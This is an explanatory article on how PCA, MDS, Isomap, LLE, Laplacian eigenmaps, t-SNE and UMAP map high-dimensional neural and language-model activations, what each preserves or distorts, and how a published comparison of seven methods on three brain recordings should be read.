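# Can UMAP and t-SNE Be Trusted to Show the Geometry of Neural Network Activations?

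## How activations become a map, and what a map can preserve

Dimensionality reduction turns data with many measurements per item into data with few, usually two or three, so that people can plot the items. The oldest technique still in wide use, principal component analysis (PCA), dates from the early twentieth century. Many of the pictures in recent papers come from two newer techniques. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), and *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) introduced uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP). Biologists use these techniques to plot cells, geneticists to plot genomes, and researchers who study how language models work internally to plot activations, the numbers that pass through a network while it processes text.

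Neuroscientists and language-model researchers both record thousands of numbers at each moment and look for a simple shape in them, such as a ring that tracks the direction an animal is facing. A two-dimensional map can reveal such a shape, but it can also create one that is not in the data, because two dimensions cannot preserve everything about a cloud of points in thousands of dimensions. If a UMAP figure shows six separate clusters, the network may sort its inputs into six kinds, or the algorithm may have split a continuous spread of points. Telling which is true requires knowing what the algorithm computes.

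### From recordings to point clouds

A brain recording made with electrodes or a microscope starts as a table with a row for each of N neurons and a column for each of T moments. Because neurons fire in brief spikes, experimenters usually smooth each neuron's spikes into a continuous rate. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) describes treating each column as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. The whole recording then forms a cloud of T points in N dimensions, and the animal's brain state traces a path through the cloud as the animal moves about.

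A language model yields the same kind of table. Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Anyone who has the model's weights can copy the vector after a chosen layer. The copy is an activation, the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. With d numbers per vector and T tokens, the table has d rows and T columns, and the point cloud has one point per token.

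An algorithm can process both tables in the same way, but the data in them differ. A brain recording covers a small sample of neurons, and cortical neurons respond with varying strength when the same stimulus is repeated. A residual stream can be recorded in full, and the same text gives practically the same vector every time. Each axis of the brain's space is a neuron, which has a location and a cell type, while each axis of the residual stream is a position in a list, and nothing in a transformer's design gives a single position its own meaning.

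### A ring, two dimensions and two distances

Point clouds from brain recordings often fill very little of their space because the points gather near a manifold, a shape that looks flat close up, such as a line, a ring, a sheet or a torus (the surface of a doughnut). Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues caution that the recorded points only sample the manifold, often sparsely and with noise. Neuroscientists also use "manifold" loosely for almost any low-dimensional structure.

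A shape's intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it, and its embedding dimension is how many straight axes it takes to contain it. A ring has intrinsic dimension one, because the angle alone locates a point, and embedding dimension two, because a ring doesn't fit on a straight line. The embedding dimension can be much larger than the intrinsic dimension. For example, the closed curve with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) still has intrinsic dimension one, because θ alone locates a point, but its embedding dimension is four. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, propose that the intrinsic dimension of brain activity reflects the variables that the activity encodes, while the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes them. Extra axes would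 be useful for processing because they allow a weighted sum of the coordinates to single out a narrower arc of the curve. On a flat circle, a weighted sum rises and falls slowly, so it responds to half the ring at once.

(Many authors also call the output of t-SNE or UMAP an "embedding". Here the output is always a "map", and "embedding dimension" keeps the meaning just given.)

Distance on the ring has two meanings as well. The ambient distance between two points is the length of a straight line through the surrounding space. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. Opposite points on the unit ring are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the ring. For points ten degrees apart, the two distances agree to about one part in a thousand. Because of this agreement, several of the methods below use short straight-line distances as estimates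 of geodesic distance and avoid relying on long ones.

Drawing the ring on a line, in one dimension, requires either cutting or folding it. A cut puts two neighbours that almost touch in the data at opposite ends of the line, 6.28 apart. Without a cut, the map coordinate f varies smoothly around the ring. The difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) then changes sign after half a turn, so it must equal zero somewhere, and there two opposite points, the farthest apart in the data, land on the same spot. A two-dimensional map has room for the ring, but the same choice between separating neighbours and putting distant points together returns whenever the data need more dimensions than the map has.

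### PCA and classical MDS

A linear method produces map axes that are weighted sums of the original axes. PCA is the standard case. It takes n points, each a vector $x_i$, subtracts their mean $\bar{x}$, and forms the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^{\top},$$

a table of how strongly each pair of original axes varies together. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of C, the directions $v$ for which $Cv=\lambda v$, and to sort them by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, which equals the variance of the data along $v$. The position of point i on map axis j is its projection on the j-th direction, $v_j^{\top}(x_i-\bar{x})$. Dividing $\lambda_j$ by the sum of all eigenvalues gives the share of the total variance that the axis displays, a figure that authors usually print beside the plot.

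PCA keeps the most variance of any linear map with a given number of axes and lets the original points be reconstructed most accurately, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by McInnes. Its axes are also easy to interpret, because each $v_j$ is a list of weights, one per neuron, so a neuroscientist can see which cells contribute most to an axis.

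The directions with the most variance may not be the most interesting, however. Neurons that fire more also vary more, and Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues warn that a few very active cells can dominate the leading axes. PCA also discards variation along the axes it leaves out, so two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be far apart along the third component. PCA with two axes preserves the flat unit ring, with half the variance on each axis, but PCA with one axis folds the ring onto a line.

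Classical multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from distances instead of coordinates. Let $D^{(2)}$ be the table of squared distances between all pairs of points, and let $J=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ be the matrix that subtracts averages. The product

$$B=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,J\,D^{(2)}J$$

converts distances into inner products. The leading eigenvectors of B, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the map coordinates.

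For straight-line distances, classical MDS gives the same map as PCA, apart from a possible flip of an axis. If X holds the centred points as rows, then $B=XX^{\top}$, while PCA works with $X^{\top}X$ up to a constant, and the two products have the same nonzero eigenvalues. With other distances, the MDS and PCA maps can differ. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, for example, use the cosine dissimilarity, $1-a\cdot b/(\|a\|\|b\|)$, which compares the pattern of two activity vectors and ignores their overall strength. A variant called metric MDS has no closed-form solution, so it moves the map points step by step until the map distances match the data distances as well as they can.

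### Isomap, LLE and Laplacian eigenmaps

Isomap applies MDS to distances along the manifold. It works in three steps:

1. Link each point to its k nearest neighbours, and give each link the straight-line distance as its length.
2. For every pair of points, find the shortest path through this network of links. Its length stands in for the geodesic distance.
3. Run classical MDS on the table of path lengths.

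With twelve evenly spaced points on the unit ring, each hop measures 0.518, and six hops from a point to its opposite add up to 3.11, close to the true distance of 3.14 along the ring. More points would bring the sum closer to the true distance. This procedure also unrolls a rolled-up sheet, which PCA cannot do.

No map with straight axes, in any number of dimensions, can reproduce the geodesic distances of a ring exactly, so even Isomap can only find the best compromise. On a ring of radius 1, the north and south points are 3.14 apart along the ring, and each is 1.57 from the east point. A map that keeps these distances must therefore put east exactly midway between north and south. It must put west at the same midpoint for the same reason, but east and west are also supposed to be 3.14 apart.

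The more practical weakness is in the first step, where a single noisy point between two distant parts of the manifold can create a link across the gap. Shortest paths between those parts will then use the shortcut. De Bodt and colleagues therefore recommend Isomap for smooth manifolds with little noise.

Locally linear embedding (LLE) does without long distances. It first describes each point as a mixture of its neighbours, by finding the weights $w_{ij}$ that minimise

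$$\sum_i\Big\|x_i-\sum_j w_{ij}x_j\Big\|^2\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_j w_{ij}=1,$$

where j runs over the neighbours of i. It then holds the weights fixed and looks for map points $y_i$ that the same mixtures reproduce, minimising $\sum_i\|y_i-\sum_j w_{ij}y_j\|^2$ under a constraint that stops the map from shrinking to a dot. If a point sits halfway between two neighbours in the data, it should sit halfway between them in the map. Nothing in either formula refers to points that are far apart.

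Laplacian eigenmaps start from the same network of neighbours. They store its links in a matrix $\Omega$ and the number of links per point in a diagonal matrix $\Delta$, then use the eigenvectors of $\Delta-\Omega$ with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues as the map's axes. These eigenvectors vary as little as possible across links, so linked points end up close together.

### t-SNE

t-SNE is a neighbour embedding, a method that places points so that near neighbours in the data stay near in the map. It converts distances into probabilities twice, once in the data and once in the map, and then moves the map points until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible.

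In the data, the probability that point i would pick point j as its neighbour follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on i:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The width $\sigma_i$ differs from point to point. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the width at which

$$2^{H_i}=\text{perplexity},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

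Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. A point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others and gives none to the rest has perplexity 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest values between 5 and 50. The search makes the widths smaller in dense regions and larger in sparse ones, so every point ends up with the same effective number of neighbours. This removes most of the information about density before the map is drawn.

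Next, t-SNE makes the probabilities symmetric, $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, which also guarantees that an outlier keeps some influence on the map. The map points $y_i$ get probabilities of their own, from a Student t-distribution instead of a Gaussian:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}s_{kl}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}.$$

t-SNE uses a Gaussian curve for the data and a Student curve for the map because of what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc on a page multiplies its area by only four. If the data around a point has ten intrinsic dimensions, far more points lie at a moderate distance from it than the page can fit at a moderate distance. The Student curve has a much heavier tail than the Gaussian, so those points can move outwards on the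 map with little penalty. Leaving the normalising sums aside, a Gaussian similarity falls to one half at 1.18 widths and to one hundredth at 3.03 widths, whereas the Student similarity reaches those levels at distances of 1 and 9.95. A ratio of about 2.6 between distances in the data therefore becomes a ratio of about ten in the map. This stretching is partly responsible for the white space between clusters in a t-SNE plot.

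The quantity that t-SNE minimises is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\,\big(\log p_{ij}-\log q_{ij}\big).$$

t-SNE's loss function penalizes the two possible errors very differently. A pair that is close in the original data (p = 0.01) but far apart in the map (q = 0.001) adds 0.023 to the loss. If the values are reversed, so that a distant pair appears close, the term is slightly negative, at −0.002. That error is penalized only indirectly, because it leaves less probability for other pairs. t-SNE therefore puts much more weight on keeping neighbours together than on keeping distant points apart.

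Minimisation proceeds by gradient descent, in small steps downhill. The gradient for one map point is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_{j}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}.$$

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) splits the t-SNE gradient into two sums. The terms with $p_{ij}$ pull point i towards its neighbours in the data, and the terms with $q_{ij}$ push it away from nearby points in the map. These forces balance in the final map.

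Many such balances exist, and which one the program reaches depends on where it starts. The 2008 version started with the points placed randomly in a tiny region. To find a good arrangement, it used early exaggeration, which multiplied every $p_{ij}$ by 4 during the first 50 of 1,000 steps. The extra attraction pulls each cluster tightly together, leaving empty space so that clusters can move past one another easily. Li and Mossel give 12 as today's standard factor.

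Van der Maaten and Hinton ran t-SNE on COIL-20, a dataset with photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 angles around a full turn. The photographs of one object should form a ring in pixel space, and t-SNE drew a closed loop for many of the objects. For objects that look alike from front and back, it pinched the loop so that the two views nearly met. It also placed the loops of four toy cars side by side, because different cars look similar at the same angle. The pinching reflects a real similarity between the photographs, but a reader without the labels could hardly have told that the pinched loops and the round ones came from identical rotations.

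The algorithm can also produce the same map from very different data. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the Gaussian formula by the same factor, so the map doesn't change. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property in a proof about misleading clusters.

### UMAP

McInnes and colleagues derive UMAP from topology and category theory, but they also describe it as a two-phase computation that builds a weighted network of neighbours and then lays that network out on the page.

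The first phase links each point $x_i$ to its k nearest neighbours. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest of them. The weight of the link from i to j is

$$w_{i\to j}=e^{-(d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)/\sigma_i},$$

and the program picks the local scale $\sigma_i$ so that the k weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Subtracting $\rho_i$ means that every point has a link of full strength, weight 1, to its nearest neighbour, however far away that neighbour is.

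A small example shows how much this step discards. Suppose k is 4, so the weights must add up to 2, and the four neighbours are at distances 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The weights are then about 1, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.09. Distances of 10, 12, 15 and 20 give the same four weights, and so do 11, 11.2, 11.5 and 12. A point in a dense region and an isolated point can therefore enter the second phase with identical links. This is deliberate, because UMAP assumes that the data lie uniformly on the manifold, an assumption listed among others in the documentation of umap-learn, the UMAP software package. Real data rarely do, so UMAP uses the local scales to stretch and shrink the space until the assumption holds.

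Links have a direction so far, since i may count j among its neighbours while j has closer ones. UMAP merges the two directions with

$$w_{ij}=w_{i\to j}+w_{j\to i}-w_{i\to j}\,w_{j\to i}.$$

Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), a guide for readers who don't know category theory, suggests reading each weight as the probability that a link exists. The formula then gives the probability that at least one of the two links exists. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.3 combine to give 0.93.

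In the second phase, each pair of map points gets a similarity

$$v_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}},$$

a close relative of t-SNE's Student curve, and the program tries to match these similarities to the weights by minimising the cross-entropy

$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term attracts linked points. The second repels unlinked points, which in theory gives UMAP an explicit penalty for placing dissimilar points together that t-SNE's cost function mostly lacks. Computing the second term for all pairs would take too long, so UMAP uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it also draws a few points at random, assumes they are not neighbours, and pushes one of the linked points away from them. The starting positions come from a method very close to Laplacian eigenmaps.

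The user sets two main parameters. The number of neighbours k, `n_neighbors`, sets the scale at which the method treats the manifold as flat. Small values show fine detail and tend to break the map into pieces, while large values show the broad arrangement but average out the detail. `min_dist` determines a and b, and so controls how tightly points can pack in the map. McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter".

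They illustrate the danger of small k with points drawn at random from a solid cube. With few neighbours, UMAP produced finer structure in the map, although the data had no structure beyond the cube itself. They compare this to seeing constellations among the stars, and advise care with small, noisy samples.

*On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) derives the cost function that UMAP actually minimises because of its sampling, which differs from the cross-entropy above. The computed weights hardly affect this function, so the map reproduces only the list of which points are near neighbours. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing the weights with yes-or-no links leaves both t-SNE and UMAP maps practically the same. It also estimates that the repulsion in UMAP's code is about m/n of the published amount,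 where m is the number of random points per link and n is the size of the dataset.

That shortfall explains how UMAP plots look. According to Damrich and colleagues, both algorithms fit the map similarities to the neighbour list multiplied by a constant, which determines how close linked points must come. For t-SNE, the constant is typically between 50n and 100n. For UMAP's sampling scheme, it is the number of pairs divided by m. With 70,000 points and m = 5, the constant is 3.5 to 7 million for t-SNE and 490 million for UMAP. The team varied the constant on a set of handwritten digits while keeping the data and neighbour lists the same. As they increased it, the clusters grew more compact and further apart, until they began to merge. As they decreased it, the clusters spread and finally overlapped. The width of the gap between two clusters on a map is therefore poor evidence about the distance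 between two groups of activations.

UMAP also has a reputation for keeping more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE, and the 2018 paper argues this from side-by-side pictures. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because UMAP starts from an orderly layout, while the original t-SNE started from a random one. Damrich and colleagues cite evidence that the starting positions strongly influence the global layout in both methods.

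### Two virtues, and how to measure them

A map can be useful in two ways. Its axes may be traceable, meaning that a researcher can tell what moving right on the page corresponds to in the original space. The arrangement of its points may also be faithful to the data. A method can do well at one of these and badly at the other.

By construction, a PCA axis can be traced back to neurons in a brain recording or to a direction in a residual stream. Researchers can test such a direction with a causal intervention, in which they add it to the activation or remove it and observe whether the model's output changes as predicted. UMAP and t-SNE provide no direction to test this way. McInnes and colleagues state that the axes of a UMAP map "have no specific meaning" and recommend PCA or a similar linear technique to anyone who needs interpretable axes. Rotating a t-SNE or UMAP plot by any angle makes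 it no better or worse, so de Bodt and colleagues advise authors to delete axis labels such as "t-SNE 1".

A map can be faithful to neighbours, distances or topology (the number of pieces and holes), and preserving one doesn't guarantee preserving the others. If a ring is cut and laid straight, nearly every point keeps its neighbours, but the hole disappears. Stretching the ring into a long ellipse preserves the hole but distorts the distances.

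For neighbours, the most common scores are trustworthiness and continuity. Trustworthiness falls when points close in the map were not close in the data. In the definition that *Channel Charting* (2018), a paper on locating radio users, gives clearly, it is

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big).$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of false neighbours of i, the points among its k nearest in the map but not among its k nearest in the data, and r(i, j) is the rank of j by distance from i in the data. A false neighbour lowers the score more the further it ranks beyond the first k. The factor in front keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) gives continuity a formula of the same form, but the sum runs over points among the k nearest in the data that are not among the k nearest in the map, and the ranks come from the map.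 Neighbour recall is a simpler measure, the share of a point's k nearest neighbours in the data that remain among its k nearest in the map.

Distance fidelity is how well distances in the map agree with distances in the data. A common measure is the correlation between the two over all pairs of points. Long distances dominate this correlation because they vary most.

The ring shows how these scores can disagree. Put twelve evenly spaced points on it and draw them in one dimension in both possible ways, by cutting the ring open and by squashing it flat onto a single axis, as PCA would. (A slight tilt of five degrees keeps squashed points from coinciding.) With k = 2, average ranks for ties, and ambient distances for the last column, the scores are:

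| One-dimensional map | Trustworthiness | Continuity | Neighbour recall | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring cut open | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Ring squashed flat | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The cut map is better on every neighbour score, and much better on recall, while the squashed map has a slightly higher distance correlation. Neither row shows that the original was a ring, because both maps lose the hole. Detecting a hole requires computing it from the original data, for instance with persistent cohomology, which counts the holes in a point cloud at every scale and keeps those that persist across many scales.

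Because neuroscientists know what the animal was doing, they often also test whether a variable such as its position can be recovered from the map. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues fit a linear decoder to 90 per cent of the data, predict the position in the remaining 10 per cent, and report the correlation between predicted and actual position. They also reconstruct the original neural activity from the map and correlate it with the recording. Finally, they estimate intrinsic dimension by counting the points within a radius r of a given point in the map and measuring how fast the count grows as r increases. The count grows in proportion to r on a line and r² on a sheet.

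Decoding is a useful test of whether a map retains information about a variable, but a high decoding score is little evidence about the geometry of the representation. On the cut ring, the map coordinate is the angle itself, so a decoder would recover the position almost perfectly even though the map has lost the ring's topology and placed two neighbours at opposite ends.

On real data, the methods differ much as the ring example suggests. De Bodt and colleagues ran PCA, metric MDS, Laplacian eigenmaps, t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE (a method that uses random walks between neighbours) on four datasets, and scored each map by recall of the ten nearest neighbours and by distance correlation. t-SNE had the best recall, while PCA and MDS had the best distance correlation. One dataset, which is close to the language-model case, contained 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia that a language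 model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers each. t-SNE and UMAP sorted the paragraphs into recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics, but PCA and MDS blurred them together. The first two principal components held only 6.6 per cent of the variance, and the distances between paragraphs were all so similar that MDS had little variation in distance to preserve.

The PCA plot is blurred because two straight axes capture very little of these vectors, so the blur doesn't prove that the islands in the neighbour embeddings are better. Those embeddings show local groupings, but the spacing between the groups is almost arbitrary. The scores also have no pass mark, because nobody knows the best recall that any two-dimensional map of a given dataset could reach. A value of 0.4 may be a failure or close to the limit. De Bodt and colleagues therefore advise researchers to treat a two-dimensional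 map as a source of hypotheses, to run clustering and other calculations on higher-dimensional data, and to test whatever the map suggests by independent means.

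## Three brain recordings analysed with seven methods

Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues ran PCA, classical MDS, Isomap, LLE, Laplacian eigenmaps, t-SNE and UMAP on the same three recordings of brain activity. The animal performed one behaviour in one recording and switched between several in another, so comparing the two may suggest whether richer behaviour calls for nonlinear methods. The team scored each map by behaviour decoding, reconstruction of the original activity and intrinsic dimension. They computed the decoding score using one map axis, then two, and so on, to see how many axes each method needed.

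### A mouse on a circular track

The simplest recording comes from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. A mouse with its head fixed moved around a circular track that floated on air, while a two-photon microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when neurons fire. The session covered 225 cells, including 92 place cells, which fire mostly when the animal is at a particular spot.

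All seven methods showed the activity going round a cycle as the mouse went round the track. Every method came close to its best decoding of position with one map axis and reached its best reconstruction with two. The estimated intrinsic dimension was around 2 throughout.

The mouse's position is a single angle, so an ideal recording would form a ring, which has intrinsic dimension 1. An estimate of 2 suggests that noise, or something else the cells respond to, spreads the points off the ring. One axis can't show a ring without cutting or folding it, even if decoding levels off after one axis. Decoding from an ideal ring would level off there too. If position runs from 0 to 360 degrees, projecting the ring onto the best single axis gives a coordinate that correlates with position at 0.78, and adding the other axis doesn't improve a linear decoder.

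Linear and nonlinear methods also both showed a ring in activity recorded from the entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus. Gonzalo Cogno, Obenhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, recorded hundreds of cells at a time while mice ran on a wheel in the dark. The cells fired in a repeating sequence that took between tens of seconds and several minutes. In an example session with 484 cells, the activity formed a ring in both the first two principal components and a two-dimensional Laplacian eigenmap, and each sequence went round the ring once.

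### A monkey about to reach

The motor-cortex recording comes from electrodes in areas of a macaque's brain that plan and drive movement. It contains 98 units, of which about 30 per cent were well-isolated single neurons and the rest mixed the spikes of several. The monkey made 800 successful reaches, 100 in each of eight directions, and the team analysed only the 100 milliseconds before each movement began. A classifier (logistic regression) then predicted the direction of each reach from the map. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines the share of its guesses for a direction that were right with the share of that direction's reaches that it found.

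PCA and MDS gave the best classification, and they needed only two axes. The nonlinear methods produced maps of lower intrinsic dimension that held less information about direction. This is likely because directions around a circle vary in only two ways, left-right and up-down. If the neurons respond roughly in proportion to those two quantities, the activity lies near a plane and has no curved structure for a nonlinear method to unfold.

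All the methods tied on reconstruction, and one axis was enough for the best score. This is odd because the classifier needed two axes to tell the directions apart. The explanation may be that the team turned the whole table of neurons and moments into one long list before correlating the reconstruction with the original. Some neurons always fire more than others, and these differences can account for much of the correlation unless the analyst evens them out first. If half of the variance in the table came from differences between neurons' average rates, predicting each neuron's average at every moment would score 0.71 without any map.

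### A mouse with several behaviours

The third recording comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, in the prefrontal cortex. The mouse moved freely along a straight track with a reward at each end, and the labels to predict were drinking, running, turning and rearing. Scores varied widely here. The nonlinear methods generally beat the linear ones, and t-SNE and UMAP did best at both classification and reconstruction, with an intrinsic dimension between 2 and 3. But LLE, which is also nonlinear, gave one of the two least clustered pictures, along with PCA.

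Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues infer that this area mainly encodes behaviour during the task. The scores don't establish that, because a map can separate four behaviours even when much of the remaining activity encodes something else.

The team also simulated the circular-track experiment with 200 cells, in a healthy mouse and in one with Alzheimer's disease. In the diseased mouse, 21 per cent of the cells were overactive and 29 per cent were unusually quiet. They mapped both versions with MDS and UMAP. The disease blurred both maps and lowered their scores, but UMAP kept more information about position than MDS and gave a lower dimension. All seven methods had agreed on this same simple loop, so noise may matter as much as the complexity of the behaviour in determining when a nonlinear method helps.

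The team concludes that linear methods often give similar results to nonlinear ones. When behaviour is more complex, nonlinear methods tend to find lower-dimensional manifolds, but these may be less interpretable. By interpretable, the team mainly means that each axis can be traced back to a weighted sum of neurons. The loss of interpretability follows from how the methods work, and the team didn't measure it. Their version of MDS also lacks such axes, although they class it as linear. It uses cosine dissimilarity, so doubling every neuron's rate wouldn't move the corresponding point on the MDS map, although it would double any weighted sum of the rates.

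### Limits of the scores

None of the three scores measures how well a map preserves distances. t-SNE and UMAP often widen the gaps between behaviours, and a classifier does at least as well on a map with wider gaps, whether or not the gaps were wide in the data. The reconstruction score mostly tests whether a map preserves neighbourhoods. The team ran LLE in reverse, finding the mixture of neighbours that describes a held-out map point and applying it to those neighbours' recorded activity. This favours methods that keep neighbours together, such as t-SNE and UMAP. The prefrontal result is good evidence that these maps separate the behaviours and keep similar moments together, but it isn't evidence that the distance between, say, the drinking and running clusters is meaningful. The review itself warns that t-SNE and UMAP may misrepresent the true geometry, citing a criticism from genomics.

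The dimension estimates have a different problem. The team counted neighbours (roughly 10 to 5,000) on each finished map instead of in the recording, so the mapping method can affect the estimate. If a map turned every distance r into r², a four-dimensional cloud would have an estimated dimension of 2. A map with three axes also can't give an estimate much above 3, and t-SNE maps seldom have more than three axes. The prefrontal estimate of 2 to 3 is close to that limit. The team says that it uses the measure only to compare maps, and that the number of neurons and the timescale strongly affect it. To show that the activity itself has a low dimension, they would need an estimate from the original recording.

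The paper describes separate training and test data for the decoder and the reconstruction, but not for the maps. Standard t-SNE has no rule for placing new points on an existing map, so the simplest procedure is to fit each map to the whole recording first. The held-out moments would then help to shape the map, though their behaviour labels wouldn't leak, because none of the seven methods uses labels. If the team drew the held-out moments at random from a continuous recording, most of them would also be right next to moments the decoder had trained on. Both effects could make methods that preserve neighbourhoods look better than they are.

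Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity* by fitting both PCA and UMAP to the training data alone. They used parametric UMAP, which trains a neural network to place the points and can therefore place new ones.

The comparison has one recording at each level of complexity. The three recordings also differ in brain area, recording technique, the behaviour to be decoded and species (two come from mice and one from a monkey). The pattern fits the idea that nonlinear methods work better for complex behaviour, but any of these other differences could have produced it.

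### Why PCA can need thousands of axes

There is also a theoretical reason to expect linear methods to struggle in some brain areas. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, consider a common kind of neuron that fires most at a preferred value of some variable, such as one heading or one spot on a track, and less and less as the variable moves away from it. They ask how many principal components it takes to capture a fixed share of the variance, such as 95 per cent, and call this number the linear dimension.

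When neurons each prefer a different angle, two angles that are far apart activate almost entirely different neurons, so their activity vectors are nearly perpendicular. As the angle changes, the activity moves along new axes and traces a ring that twists through many dimensions. Narrower tuning makes the ring twist through more dimensions.

The mathematics is short for evenly spaced neurons with bell-shaped tuning. The covariance of two neurons depends only on the difference between their preferred angles, and for a covariance table of this kind the eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of that dependence. If σ is the tuning width as a fraction of the full circle, they are

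$$\lambda_p\propto e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2p^2},$$

where p is a whole number, positive or negative, that counts waves around the circle. A narrow bump has a wide Fourier transform, so when σ is small the eigenvalues fall off slowly and many components matter. Reaching 95 per cent of the variance takes about 0.44/σ components. With a width of 0.075, or 27 degrees, that is about six. With a width of 0.01 it is about 44, although the intrinsic dimension is still one.

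The number of components grows exponentially with the number of variables, because each component has one whole number p for every variable. De and Chaudhuri calculate that neurons with broad tuning to eight variables need more than 600,000 components to reach 95 per cent of the variance, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 5.3 for each variable. They prove similar growth for neurons whose response is a product of separate factors, as when attention scales the response to an image. In that case the growth doesn't require narrow tuning. These results assume unlimited data and no noise, and noise would increase the number of components needed.

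De and Chaudhuri's statement that common methods would completely miss such shapes is too strong for a single angle. In the same idealised model, once PCA has subtracted the mean, its two leading components are the cosine and sine of the angle, so a two-dimensional PCA plot still shows a ring. With a width of 0.01, that plot would hold only about 7 per cent of the variance, so anyone who used the variance to count dimensions would be badly misled. The next pair of components has a variance within about 1 per cent of the first pair's, so noise or a small sample of cells could easily mix the pairs and spoil the ring.

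How much this matters depends on the brain area. Some place cells are very narrowly tuned, responding to less than 1 per cent of a large enclosure. Head direction cells are broadly tuned, so PCA overstates their dimension only mildly.

PCA has nevertheless worked well on many recordings, and De and Chaudhuri suggest two reasons. Laboratory tasks may be too simple to reveal the full dimension of neural activity. Motor cortex may also work differently, by turning a starting state into a pattern of activity over time that stays close to a flat subspace. The second reason fits the reaching result, where two linear axes did best.

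The explanation from simple tasks predicts that the linear dimension should rise quickly as a task gains parameters. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex*, published in July 2025, offers a partial test in two monkeys. For any single task, two to four components explained 90 per cent of the variance. For all the tasks together, the same share required about eight components in premotor cortex and about five in primary motor and somatosensory cortex. The rise is modest, but combining different tasks is not the same as adding parameters to one task, so the result is weak evidence either way.

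### The case against trusting either family

In *High-dimensional cortical signals reveal rich bimodal and working memory-like representations*, Kristensen, Kesgin and Jörntell (2024) dispute that nonlinear methods come closer to the truth. They argue that getting fewer dimensions from a nonlinear method doesn't show that the discarded dimensions were irrelevant to the brain. The method may produce a clean low-dimensional picture by magnifying whatever fits it and dropping the rest. Nobody knows how the brain reads its own activity, so in their view linear and nonlinear methods both rest on arbitrary assumptions about how it does so.

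Their evidence comes from the touch area of the cortex in anaesthetised rats. In five experiments, each with 36 to 70 neurons, it took 27 to 55 principal components to capture 95 per cent of the variance in spontaneous activity. The team then tested whether the minor components carried information. In one experiment, a nearest-neighbour classifier using all the components up to the 95 per cent mark distinguished activity during touch from spontaneous activity with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy rose as the classifier used more components, so a plot of the first two or three would have left out real signal.

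The high component counts don't by themselves show that the activity is truly high-dimensional, because De and Chaudhuri's curved manifolds and random spiking would also produce high counts. The team worked at a resolution of one millisecond, and the number of components dropped steeply at coarser resolutions, as it would if much of the variation were independent noise in each neuron. But some of the fine timing was informative. The activity differed between touches with and without a flash of coloured light, and this difference vanished when the team averaged over 300 milliseconds.

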